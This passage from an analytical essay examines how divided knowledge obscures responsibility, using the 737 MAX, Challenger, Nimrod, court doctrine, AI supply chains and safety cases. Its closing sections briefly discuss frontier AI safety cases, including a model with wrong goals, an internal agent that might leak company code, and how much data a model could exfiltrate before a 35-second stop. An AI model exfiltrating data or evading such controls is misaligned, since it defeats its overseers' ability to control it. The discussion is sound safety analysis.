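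The rules contributed to this by directing attention to the parts of the aircraft that had changed and the parts affected by those changes. The sensors were in neither group, since they were the same as before and MCAS didn't alter how they worked, but they did affect MCAS. The review team therefore recommended also examining parts that affect the changed ones.

Nobody had some of the missing knowledge. A false sensor reading set off several warnings at once, which could distract pilots from the moving stabilizer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not examined how the combined warnings would affect pilots' responses.

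### Whether people failed to join the parts

Employees at Boeing had several of the necessary facts. In December 2015 an engineer who was also a delegated certifier asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. The same engineer raised concerns in June 2016, after a test pilot found that MCAS repeatedly counteracted his attempts to adjust the stabilizer. That month, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

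Boeing's engineers and pilots met on June 22, 2016, to settle the matter. According to Boeing, they discussed the possibility of a faulty sensor causing repeated activation. The group decided that no redesign was needed because crews could manage with familiar techniques.

The people at the meeting did put some of the parts together. They connected the faulty sensor with repeated activation, but relied on a mistaken view of how pilots would respond. The simulator result from 2012 should have made them doubt that view, but the investigators' account doesn't show whether anyone mentioned it at the meeting.

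The connection between Boeing and the FAA was weaker. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. The FAA at first kept approval of the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated it in the last months before certification. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organization, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. Delegated certifiers generally had to try to resolve a problem within Boeing before involving the FAA's experts.

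The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way, and the team reasoned that a formal FAA paper on this would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

### Whether people withheld what they knew

Evidence also suggests that Boeing employees deliberately limited what they told outsiders. One of the MAX programme's main goals was that pilots of the previous 737 should not need simulator training. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that presenting MCAS as new might have "greater certification and training impact." They decided to use the name MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A delegated certifier accepted the plan.

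Boeing replies that its employees repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and described it as new. The House Committee accepts that Boeing didn't hide MCAS from the FAA, and that the system was technically part of Speed Trim. The committee says it is difficult to know whether removing MCAS from manuals and not disclosing test results were deliberately deceptive or merely poor judgement. A draft FAA review found gaps in the information Boeing provided but no breach of the rules.

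The evidence that people withheld information is therefore strong for the 2013 plan and the unsent notice about the alert, but weaker for the redesign of MCAS. Different people probably failed in different ways. Teal lacked facts that others had, the people at the June 2016 meeting misjudged the danger, and the employees in 2013 chose a description they hoped would attract less scrutiny.

### Who was responsible

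Teal resembles the commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's weapon example because he had the role but didn't understand the system's limits. The engineer who raised the concerns was more like the programmers in that example but, unlike them, spoke up. If control requires one person to understand the system, perhaps nobody was properly in control, although Teal may have been "in the position to understand" because he could have asked.

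One person who knew all the important facts and had the authority to change the design could probably have prevented the crashes. The remedy was known, since the tanker already used more than one sensor. But the engineer who noticed two of the main dangers could not get the design changed. If Teal had known the same facts, he might also have accepted the view that pilots would cope. He had a strong interest in keeping training requirements low, and received Boeing shares for helping to keep the programme on schedule.

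The third pilot on the earlier Lion Air flight helped save the aircraft by recognizing that the stabilizer was not moving as it should, probably without knowing about MCAS. His case is some evidence against the view that one person must understand the system. A short, clear instruction might have helped other crews do the same. But after the first crash, regulators ordered airlines to give pilots such instructions, and the second crash still happened.

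Investigators disagree about the 2019 Ethiopian crash. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian investigators, who attributed it to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after false sensor readings. In Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB says the crew could have recovered if they had managed the event properly using existing procedures. The NTSB (2022) published its comments itself after the Ethiopian investigators left them out of their final report. But crews had received written instructions without formal training, so Boeing and the regulators shared responsibility for the pilots' preparation, even if better flying would have saved the aircraft.

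Boeing is the clearest case of group responsibility under List's conditions because it chose the design, controlled the release and had reasonable access to the evidence. It is less clear whether Boeing knew that MCAS was unsafe. For a group to know something, Bird requires its findings to feed into its actions or further thinking, but Boeing copied the slow test into one document after another without changing the design.

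The view that people share responsibility also fits well, because many of those with relevant knowledge worked for the same company and could talk to each other, and some did. But blame should depend on their roles. The engineer who asked about the sensor did more than the colleague who wrongly said that MCAS would shut down, and both had less power than the managers. Friedenberg and Halpern's idea that blame falls as coordination becomes harder would reduce the delegated certifiers' share, because Boeing's procedures discouraged them from going straight to the FAA, but it would not excuse the people who designed those procedures.

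Boeing's nominal integrator lacked the necessary knowledge, and the FAA had delegated much of the work of integration. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers have safety specialists who are independent of the designers and have the authority to influence the design. Independence matters because an integrator who shared the designers' assumptions about pilots might have reached the same conclusion as the people at the June 2016 meeting.

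The 737 MAX crashes give little support to the idea of an unavoidable responsibility gap. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from the Indonesian investigation of the first crash, listed nine contributing factors. Having many causes made the blame harder to divide, but it was still possible to find someone blameworthy. MCAS also followed fixed rules and didn't learn, so its makers could have predicted what it would do with a false reading. The case is therefore a poor test of Matthias's worry about machines whose behaviour nobody can foresee.

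### The courts and the law

In January 2021 US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to defer the case. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines. The agreement attributed the deception to two technical pilots and said that senior management had not facilitated it.

Prosecutors charged only one individual, Forkner. They relied partly on messages from November 2016, when he found MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator and told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. The verdict shows how divided knowledge can make an individual's guilt hard to prove, though it doesn't establish what Forkner knew.

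In 2024 prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken its agreement with them, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. Prosecutors then agreed in 2025 to drop the charge in return for further payments and safety spending, and the judge dismissed the case that November. Boeing had meanwhile accepted civil liability for the Ethiopian crash, but no court had convicted any individual over either crash by the end of 2025.

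Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, and the FAA had independent experts evaluate the new design, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that moves critical flight controls without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. They must also disclose failures they expect to have hazardous or catastrophic results. The Act forbids supervisors to interfere with delegated certifiers' work.

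These duties would have covered MCAS, and probably the simulator result too, making it much harder to leave the FAA with only a partial description. But the FAA would still have needed somebody to notice that reliance on one sensor, repeated activation and a slow pilot response were deadly in combination.

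## Whether dividing knowledge lets people escape responsibility

If people are responsible only for what they knew or should have known, a company can protect its managers by arranging the work so that none of them learns too much. This is a problem for every view that allows understanding to stay divided. A developer could split a project so finely that nobody sees the danger in it, then truthfully say that all its employees did their jobs.

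Organized ignorance is an arrangement of work or information that keeps people from knowing what would make them responsible. It differs from ordinary specialization, which every large project needs. In the invented hospital, the designer of the triage model doesn't know how nurses work, and nobody does wrong by letting designers concentrate on software. Specialization is acceptable if the people who divide the work have good reason to expect important facts to reach whoever needs them. But it can become organized ignorance without anyone planning it.

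### Secrecy that nobody intends

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned that cold could affect the O-rings, the rubber seals that keep hot gas inside the boosters. They advised against launching below 53°F. Under pressure from NASA, the company's managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

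The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first suspected misconduct at NASA. She changed her mind after years of studying archives that held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains that managers and engineers had agreed for years that the O-rings were an acceptable risk. When a flight damaged them, engineers analysed the damage and judged it safe to fly again. Each successful flight then became a reason to accept similar damage next time.

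Everyone at NASA knew about the damage, but the people responsible for oversight couldn't see how serious it was. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy in *System Effects*. An organization's structure, and its overseers' dependence on others for information, can keep the overseers from seeing how serious a problem is. NASA reviewed the risks at four levels before each launch. At the lowest level, engineers spent whole days arguing over thick packages of charts. By the top level, their work had been cut to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data was gone. NASA's safety staff couldn't run independent tests. An outside safety panel inspected only occasionally, and heard about a problem only if engineers had already called it serious.

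Vaughan's explanation fits the years of accepted damage better than the final evening, when managers heard a clear objection and overruled it. But she found that divided knowledge can also mislead people who are trying to learn the truth, including the presidential commission that investigated the accident. The commission had three months and relied on briefings from its investigators. Of the 15 working engineers who joined the teleconference on the eve of the launch, it called only the seven who had opposed launching to testify. The participants had joined from three places, and they first learned what had happened at the other two when they read Vaughan's draft years later.

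It is hard to blame anyone for a structure whose effects nobody has noticed, but easier once somebody has pointed out the effects and people keep the structure anyway. The commission told NASA to create a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all the agency's safety staff. NASA created the office without that authority, and safety staff at its centres still got their money from the activities they oversaw. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth because foam had struck it during launch, and investigators found nearly the same organizational causes. NASA had much less excuse the second time, although Vaughan adds that budget decisions by the White House and Congress had undermined some of its reforms.

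### Ignorance that people want

Some people prefer not to know, which the sociologist Linsey McGoey calls strategic ignorance. Her definition, quoted in *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations*, includes insulating oneself from unsettling information and using what is unknown to "deny liability in the aftermath of disaster". In *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012), she argues that ignorance can therefore be an asset to an institution. An institution can keep an embarrassing fact hidden by stopping an inquiry. In the University of Essex's *Ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong* (2019), McGoey gives the example of the British government pressing to halt an investigation into bribery at the arms company BAE Systems.

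The legal philosopher David Luban wrote about "contrived ignorance", in which people arrange not to learn something so that they can later deny having known it. They are to blame for this, but how much may depend on what they would have done had they known. An executive who arranges not to learn that a model is faulty seems about as bad as one who releases it knowingly if they would have released it anyway, and less bad if they would have stopped the release, though nobody can observe which they would have done. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal scholar Alexander Sarch argues that courts should treat wilful ignorance as knowledge only when it is as blameworthy as knowledge would have been.

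Innocent ignorance can also become wilful. *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (2022) treats wilful ignorance as a process, not a simple choice between knowing and ignoring, and separates what people know from what they want to know. For example, a manufacturer might test its triage model only on complete records because they are the easiest to get. If a manager later realizes that incomplete records might reveal a problem and decides not to collect any for that reason, the ignorance becomes wilful, even though the tests haven't changed.

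### Adding up what employees know

US courts have had to decide whether a company can escape liability because no single employee knew enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit upheld the bank's conviction for failing to report cash withdrawals. Banks had 15 days to report any cash transaction over $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

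The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". Under this instruction, if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and two others each knew another part, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank was convicted, but its co-defendants, McDonough and two former head tellers, were not.

On appeal, the bank argued that this instruction let jurors convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit replied that companies "compartmentalize knowledge" and can't plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee had all the information. This is the collective knowledge doctrine. In the logicians' terms, the court counted the employees' distributed knowledge as the bank's own.

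One objection is that adding together what different employees know doesn't produce a guilty mind. People who knowingly break a rule see that they are breaking it and go ahead. If three employees each know only a third of the rule, none of them sees that they are breaking it. The doctrine would also imply that a company with 50,000 employees knows almost everything, and that a company that trains its staff well is guiltier than one that doesn't.

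The 1987 decision is less open to this objection than it seems, because jurors also had to find that the bank had acted wilfully. That required either that an employee had acted wilfully or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. There was also evidence that individual employees knew enough. A former teller testified that she knew the withdrawals were reportable, and that a head teller had once chosen not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". So the case doesn't show that a court would convict a company whose staff had honestly failed to put the facts together.

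The D.C. Circuit (2010), another federal appeals court, considered that possibility. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactively contaminated materials, under contracts that required it to avoid and disclose conflicts of interest. According to *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, the trial court's 2013 opinion in the same case, SAIC was also a subcontractor of British Nuclear Fuels, which was decontaminating government buildings in Tennessee and intended to sell material recycled from the site.

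The government sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes contractors who knowingly make false claims for payment. The trial judge told jurors to combine the knowledge of all SAIC's employees into "one collective pool of information". The jurors found SAIC liable, and the tripled damages and penalties came to about $6.5 million. The D.C. Circuit overturned the False Claims Act judgment but upheld the finding that SAIC had broken its contracts. The court objected that jurors could have found SAIC liable under the Act even if no employee knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts.

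Dividing knowledge doesn't let companies escape the False Claims Act, because the Act covers "deliberate ignorance" and "reckless disregard" of the truth as well as actual knowledge. The D.C. Circuit said that a plaintiff may be able to establish either by proving that a company's structure kept it from learning the relevant facts. This is a better test for organized ignorance than adding up what employees know, because it depends on how the company became ignorant. The First Circuit's test of organizational indifference is similar. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that knowledge under the Act depends on what the defendant actually believed, but it didn't settle whose beliefs count when the defendant is a company.

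Neither court's approach works well when different companies hold the facts. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the manufacturer of the triage model would be treated as knowing whatever its designer and its tester knew. But the nurse who knows how often blood pressure readings go missing works for the hospital, so that knowledge would not be attributed to the manufacturer. A company might therefore still protect itself by leaving some knowledge with its customers, even if it can't do so by dividing knowledge among its departments.

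### What AI developers feel responsible for

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who work on AI, including four university researchers, seven contributors to open-source projects and employees of eight companies. Participants consistently accepted that AI systems could do harm, but thought that dealing with it was someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team.

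Widder and Nafus explain this partly by modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that programmers can use without knowing how they work inside. This is a sensible way to manage a large project, but it also discourages people from looking beyond their own part. One participant compared himself to somebody who makes pipe-making equipment and can't stop a customer from using it to make gun barrels. An engineer who had built a translation demonstration out of existing components didn't think it was his job to deal with biased output. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the client was ultimately responsible.

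The translation engineer's ignorance resembles structural secrecy, because Widder and Nafus thought he was stating what he believed to be facts, not making excuses. Another participant, the technical lead at a company that makes virtual-reality software for defence clients, came closer to wilful ignorance. He was glad that programme managers handled conversations with customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". His company was changing its procedures to keep him out of those conversations altogether.

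People could see harms clearly when their work brought them close enough. One participant looked through videos that a client had sent for what it called "object tracking". The videos showed garment workers on shifts from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and she realized that the system would report anyone who took a break. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. If a contractor had prepared the videos for her, she might never have known what the system would do.

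The study can't show how common these attitudes are, because it was small and the researchers found some participants through people they already knew. It also doesn't show that anyone divided the work to keep developers ignorant. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster reviews the research literature and names modularity and the supply-chain metaphor as one of four common barriers to responsible work on AI. That suggests the pattern extends beyond these 27 people.

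### What companies can see along a supply chain

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, consider how knowledge is divided between companies. They reason from European law and the way companies sell AI as an online service, and collected no new data. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see who else is involved in a system. A company generally knows the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those businesses deal with, but little beyond that. Assessing a model's risks requires knowledge of both how it was made and how people use it, and often nobody knows enough about both.

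*Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a language model before a conversation starts. Several companies in a chain can each add instructions, which together shape the model's answers, but each company can see only its own.

Cobbe and colleagues also argue that providers structure these chains to their own advantage. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can change the terms of use or withdraw the service at any time, yet its contracts disclaim responsibility for the results of customers' use. Providers also tend to describe themselves as "processors" of customers' data, a role with limited duties under European law, even when they use the data for their own purposes. The EU's highest court has repeatedly ruled that the facts matter more than a contract's wording.

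A provider's claim not to know something is stronger evidence of organized ignorance if the provider has kept control. If it studies customers' data to improve its model but says it can't tell what they use the model for, it has probably chosen what to look at. But this argument shows only that providers have the motive and means to stay ignorant, not what any of them intended. A provider may also have a good reason not to examine customers' data closely, such as protecting their privacy.

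*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why an organization that uses AI may be unaware of risks from earlier in the chain:

- A supplier keeps what it knows to itself, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality.
- A supplier doesn't realize that it has created a risk.
- The risk comes from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, and appears only when someone uses the system.

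Buyers may lack information because somebody withholds it or because they fail to ask for it. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 71 practitioners who work with language models, and concluded that people may trust other companies in the supply chain too much when they know little about the chain or have less power than their suppliers.

After a failure, it can be hard to tell which explanation is true. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) attributes this to a lack of common standards and reliable records along the chain, which lets each company plausibly blame another and creates a "nobody's fault" environment.

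### Confidentiality and whistleblowers

Confidentiality can also keep knowledge divided inside an AI company or prevent it from reaching the public. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. They considered ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill US senators introduced in 2025, sought to protect staff who report either violations of the law or a "substantial and specific danger" from AI.

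Such protection helps most when one person can see the whole danger. The triage model's tester knows only that the test records were unusually complete, which is neither a crime nor a specific danger. To find the danger, the tester would have to ask a nurse how often readings go missing, but a confidentiality agreement might forbid staff to discuss the tests with customers. When knowledge is divided, protecting people who ask other teams and companies questions may matter as much as protecting those who make accusations.

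### Whether requiring one person would prevent this

Requiring one person to understand an AI system may not stop a company from escaping responsibility. Defenders of the requirement could say that the company would have to find somebody who understands the system, but it could instead appoint someone and keep that person uninformed. NASA's top reviewers approved launches on the basis of two pages, and Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor. Widder and Nafus found that AI companies often left ethics work to contractors or low-status staff, who are unlikely to know much about the whole system or to have the power to change it.

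The defender can reply that an uninformed appointee doesn't meet the requirement. That is true, but if the requirement is a condition for blaming someone, a company benefits when nobody understands its system, because then nobody is to blame. The company can also say that nobody could have understood the system. According to *No One to Blame*, portraying AI as too complex to govern is one of the conditions that make accountability impossible.

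If having one person who understands the system is instead a condition for running it, the company has to find that person or switch the system off. Similarly, a company that must show before a release that its staff can jointly predict the system's behaviour gains nothing by isolating them from each other. Companies can get around either rule if regulators check only that a post or procedure exists. Requiring one person to understand the system has a modest advantage, because an examiner can test one person more easily than a team.

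### Telling innocent from organized ignorance

What people wrote before an accident is usually better evidence of their motives than what they say afterwards. Investigators could compare several kinds of record.

| What to examine | Suggests innocent specialization | Suggests organized ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for dividing the work | Skill, speed or privacy | Avoiding liability |
| Questions between teams or companies | People ask them and get answers | Managers discourage them or leave them unanswered |
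| Summaries for senior staff | Doubts and conflicting results stay in | They disappear on the way up |
| What the company monitors | Harm as well as sales and performance | Only sales and performance |
| Response to a known gap | Someone tries to close it | The gap stays because it is convenient |

No single row is conclusive evidence of intent. Doubts disappeared from NASA's summaries although nobody seems to have planned it, and a small company may monitor little because it has no money. The best evidence of intent is the stated reasons and the response to a known gap.

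The law could require companies to create these records in the ordinary course of work by logging safety questions from other teams and from customers, keeping the full analysis behind each summary, and recording who decided not to run a test and why. Courts could then presume that a company knew whatever it would have learned by asking an obvious question, unless it could show that it made a reasonable effort to find out. This presumption would go further than the D.C. Circuit, which required the plaintiff to prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness.

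Records have limits, though. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which draws on a survey of organizations that use algorithmic systems, points out that people probably need to understand a system in detail, including how its parts interact, to decide what to record about it. People who each know one part might therefore keep excellent records of every part but none of how the parts work together. A company that fears lawsuits may also record less, unless courts treat missing records as evidence against it.

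For the triage model, the most useful record might be a list of the designer's assumptions, with a space beside each for the name of whoever checked it. An empty space beside "blood pressure readings are rarely missing" might only mean that somebody forgot to check, but if a manager had written "do not ask the hospitals", the manufacturer could hardly say that it didn't know.

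## Whether hazard analyses and safety cases can hold the understanding

A list of the designer's assumptions is a very simple safety document. Dangerous industries write much more thorough ones, partly to preserve what people know after they leave. Guidance from the UK's Ministry of Defence (MOD) recommends written safety records because staff change jobs often and large organizations lose knowledge over time. A document could also combine what different people know. The designer, the tester and the nurse could each write a part, and nobody would have to keep it all in mind. But somebody still has to see how the parts relate, and people can finish a document without anyone doing so.

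A hazard analysis records a search for ways a system could cause harm, and a safety case sets out an argument that the system is safe enough.

### Going through the parts

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system one part at a time. In a common version, a team takes five steps:

1. List the parts and what each is supposed to do.
2. List the ways each part could fail, which are its failure modes.
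3. Work out the causes of each failure and its effects on the rest of the system.
4. Rate each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe its effects are, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect in time.
5. Multiply the three ratings and deal with the highest results first.

In the invented hospital, the parts would include the blood pressure monitor, the triage model and the nurse's screen. An FMEA would probably include the false readings that a worn cuff can give. It might also have a row for a reading that never reaches the model. Suppose the designer rates this failure 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 5 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to a priority score of 90. The score depends on who fills in the row, because a nurse who knew about crowded nights might rate the frequency 8, which would raise the score to 360.

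The team might also never write that row, because on a crowded night no part has failed. The monitor works, the model treats the missing reading as its designer intended, and the nurse hasn't reached the patient yet.

### Looking for unsafe interactions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for harm that arises from the way working parts interact. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four stages, which the hospital could apply as follows:

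1. **Choose the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.** The loss is that a patient dies while waiting. The hazard is that a very sick patient waits and nobody checks on them.
2. **Map who or what controls what, and what information they receive.** The nurse decides who can wait, using the model's score.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each action, the team considers whether a hazard could follow if nobody takes it, if somebody takes it when it is harmful, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or too short a time.
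4. **Work out why each unsafe action might happen.**

One of the nurse's actions is to send a patient to the waiting room. In stage three, the team would notice that this could be unsafe if nobody has taken the patient's blood pressure yet. In stage four, they might realize that the nurse would do it because the screen shows a reassuring score and doesn't indicate that the model filled in the missing reading.

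The analysis revealed the crowded-night failure only because the team included someone who knew about the missing-reading rule and someone who knew about the ward. A team made up only of designers might have dismissed this failure as too rare to matter.

| Problem | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| A worn cuff gives false readings | Likely to find it, because a part has failed | May find it when the team considers why a score was wrong |
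| On crowded nights, scores appear before readings | Easy to miss, because every part works as intended | Likely to raise it, because the team has to consider timing |
| The model underrates the risk to patients with a rare illness | Can list "score too low", but not for which patients | Has the same limit |

For the last row, both methods depend on tests, and on someone choosing the right patients to test the model on, because engineers can't identify a trained model's mistakes from its design.

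Some evidence suggests that a few people can use STPA to learn a lot about a large system. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in a service. Google, which ran the study, judged in hindsight that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. When Mylius wrote, AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic method for finding hazards.

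### A short safety case for the triage model

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote a standard definition, on which a safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given use in a given setting. It has four main ingredients:

- **Claims** are statements about the system that the authors want readers to accept.
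- **Arguments** explain why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a claim.
- **Evidence** includes test results, analyses and records.
- **Assumptions** are things the authors take to be true without establishing them.

For the triage model, the main claim might be that triage at this hospital is at least as safe with the model as without it. The argument is that this is true if the model ranks patients accurately, handles missing readings and makes only mistakes that nurses will catch.

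| Smaller claim | Evidence, and who supplies it | Assumption | Who could check the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ranks patients accurately | The tester: results on old records | New patients' records will be as complete as the old ones | The nurse |
| The model copes with missing readings | The designer: a test after deleting 2% of readings at random | Readings go missing rarely and at random | The nurse |
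| Nurses catch the remaining mistakes | The hospital manager: a trial on quiet mornings | Nurses have time to question scores and can tell when a reading was missing | The nurse for the time, the designer for what the screen shows |

Every row contains an assumption in one person's work about someone else's. The last column makes the document useful because a clerk with no medical or technical training could send each assumption to the person named there. The nurse would reject the first two immediately.

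This check would miss some mistakes because they aren't in any row. Suppose that on 5% of nights so many readings are missing that the scores are unreliable, and that on 5% of nights the nurses are too busy to question them. If the two problems were unrelated, they would coincide on one night in 400, or about once a year. But if crowding causes both, they could coincide on one night in 20, or about 18 times a year. The designer and the manager could each report 5% correctly, and the safety case would still understate the danger unless somebody realized that both figures described the same nights.

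### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, *Zen and Safety Cases*, 2017). Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

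Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the finding that fuel most likely caused the loss when it overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot air duct. The danger came from combining changes to the aircraft. The manufacturer had added a cooling system to the ducts in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which was supposed to find this kind of danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the MOD team in charge of the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years, ending in March 2005, and cost more than £400,000.

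The Nimrod safety case listed the fatal hazard as H73. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the finding that BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was both, and nobody had assessed it properly. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE nevertheless gave the MOD team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the work and that they could sign it off. According to Army Technology, the head of the MOD team later told the inquest that an explosion in the compartment covered by H73 was officially rated "improbable". In November 2004, while the work was continuing, a duct of the same kind had ruptured on another Nimrod.

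Haddon-Cave blamed the failure mainly on a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to look for dangers, so the safety case became an exercise in ticking boxes. He also found that consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote many of the MOD's safety cases, that the people who operated it had too little say, and that auditors tended to check how the consultants had worked instead of whether they were right.

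In the Nimrod case, unlike that of the invented hospital, somebody had written the danger down. The document listed H73 as open, but nobody treated this as a reason to stop. An integrator would have helped only if they had read the list and had the authority to act on it.

The crash is also evidence in favour of safety cases, since Haddon-Cave thought a competent one would have prevented it. He recommended keeping them, but making them short and easy to understand, and having the organization write its own with front-line staff heavily involved. The work had been divided among three organizations, but he still found people at fault. His report criticized ten individuals by name, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

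### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues and Marie Buhl and colleagues proposed in separate papers that AI developers write safety cases before deploying their most capable models. The UK AI Security Institute took up the idea the same year. Its researchers have since published sketches of what such cases might contain, including one for the claim that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks and one for an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak the company's code.

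Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law, find much of this work too far removed from established practice. They point out that in one of the sketches, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. This omission matters a great deal when knowledge is divided between the people who run hacking tests, who know how the model scored, and security experts, who know how real attacks work. To write the argument, somebody has to explain why the scores are a good guide to real attacks.

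They also object that AI developers tend to write safety cases after building a model. An aircraft is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during tests. By the time a model is ready for release, its developers may have forgotten why they trained it as they did, or moved to another project.

Companies have begun to try safety cases on real models. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic says his group considered nine ways a model with the wrong goals might cause harm, and wrote a couple of pages on each explaining why the evidence suggested a low risk. The group had previously written detailed cases for hypothetical models, but found that a real model brought many practical constraints, such as exactly what security the company had in place.

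OpenAI has moved some of this work to an earlier stage. In September 2026, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. The company called these safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

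A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives details of these guidelines:

- After the training team writes its safety case, a colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it and assesses the risk independently. The team must reply.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.
- The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case.
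- If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start its plan for pausing all the affected runs.

The dissenting report is a good defence against the belief that a system is "safe anyway", because it gives somebody the job of doubting. The vetoes are useful only if doubts reach the leaders. Before the *Challenger* launch, doubts did not reach NASA's top reviewers.

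In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before it moves to the next stage. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Judging whether 35 seconds is fast enough requires knowledge from several teams. In that time, a model that somehow got an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second connection could send more than 400 megabytes, in addition to whatever it sent before anyone noticed. The engineers who built the stop system know how quickly it works. The security team knows which files a model could reach, and the people who test models know whether it could find them. A safety case that included only the stopping time would be accurate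 but not very informative.

### Whether reviewers find the flaws

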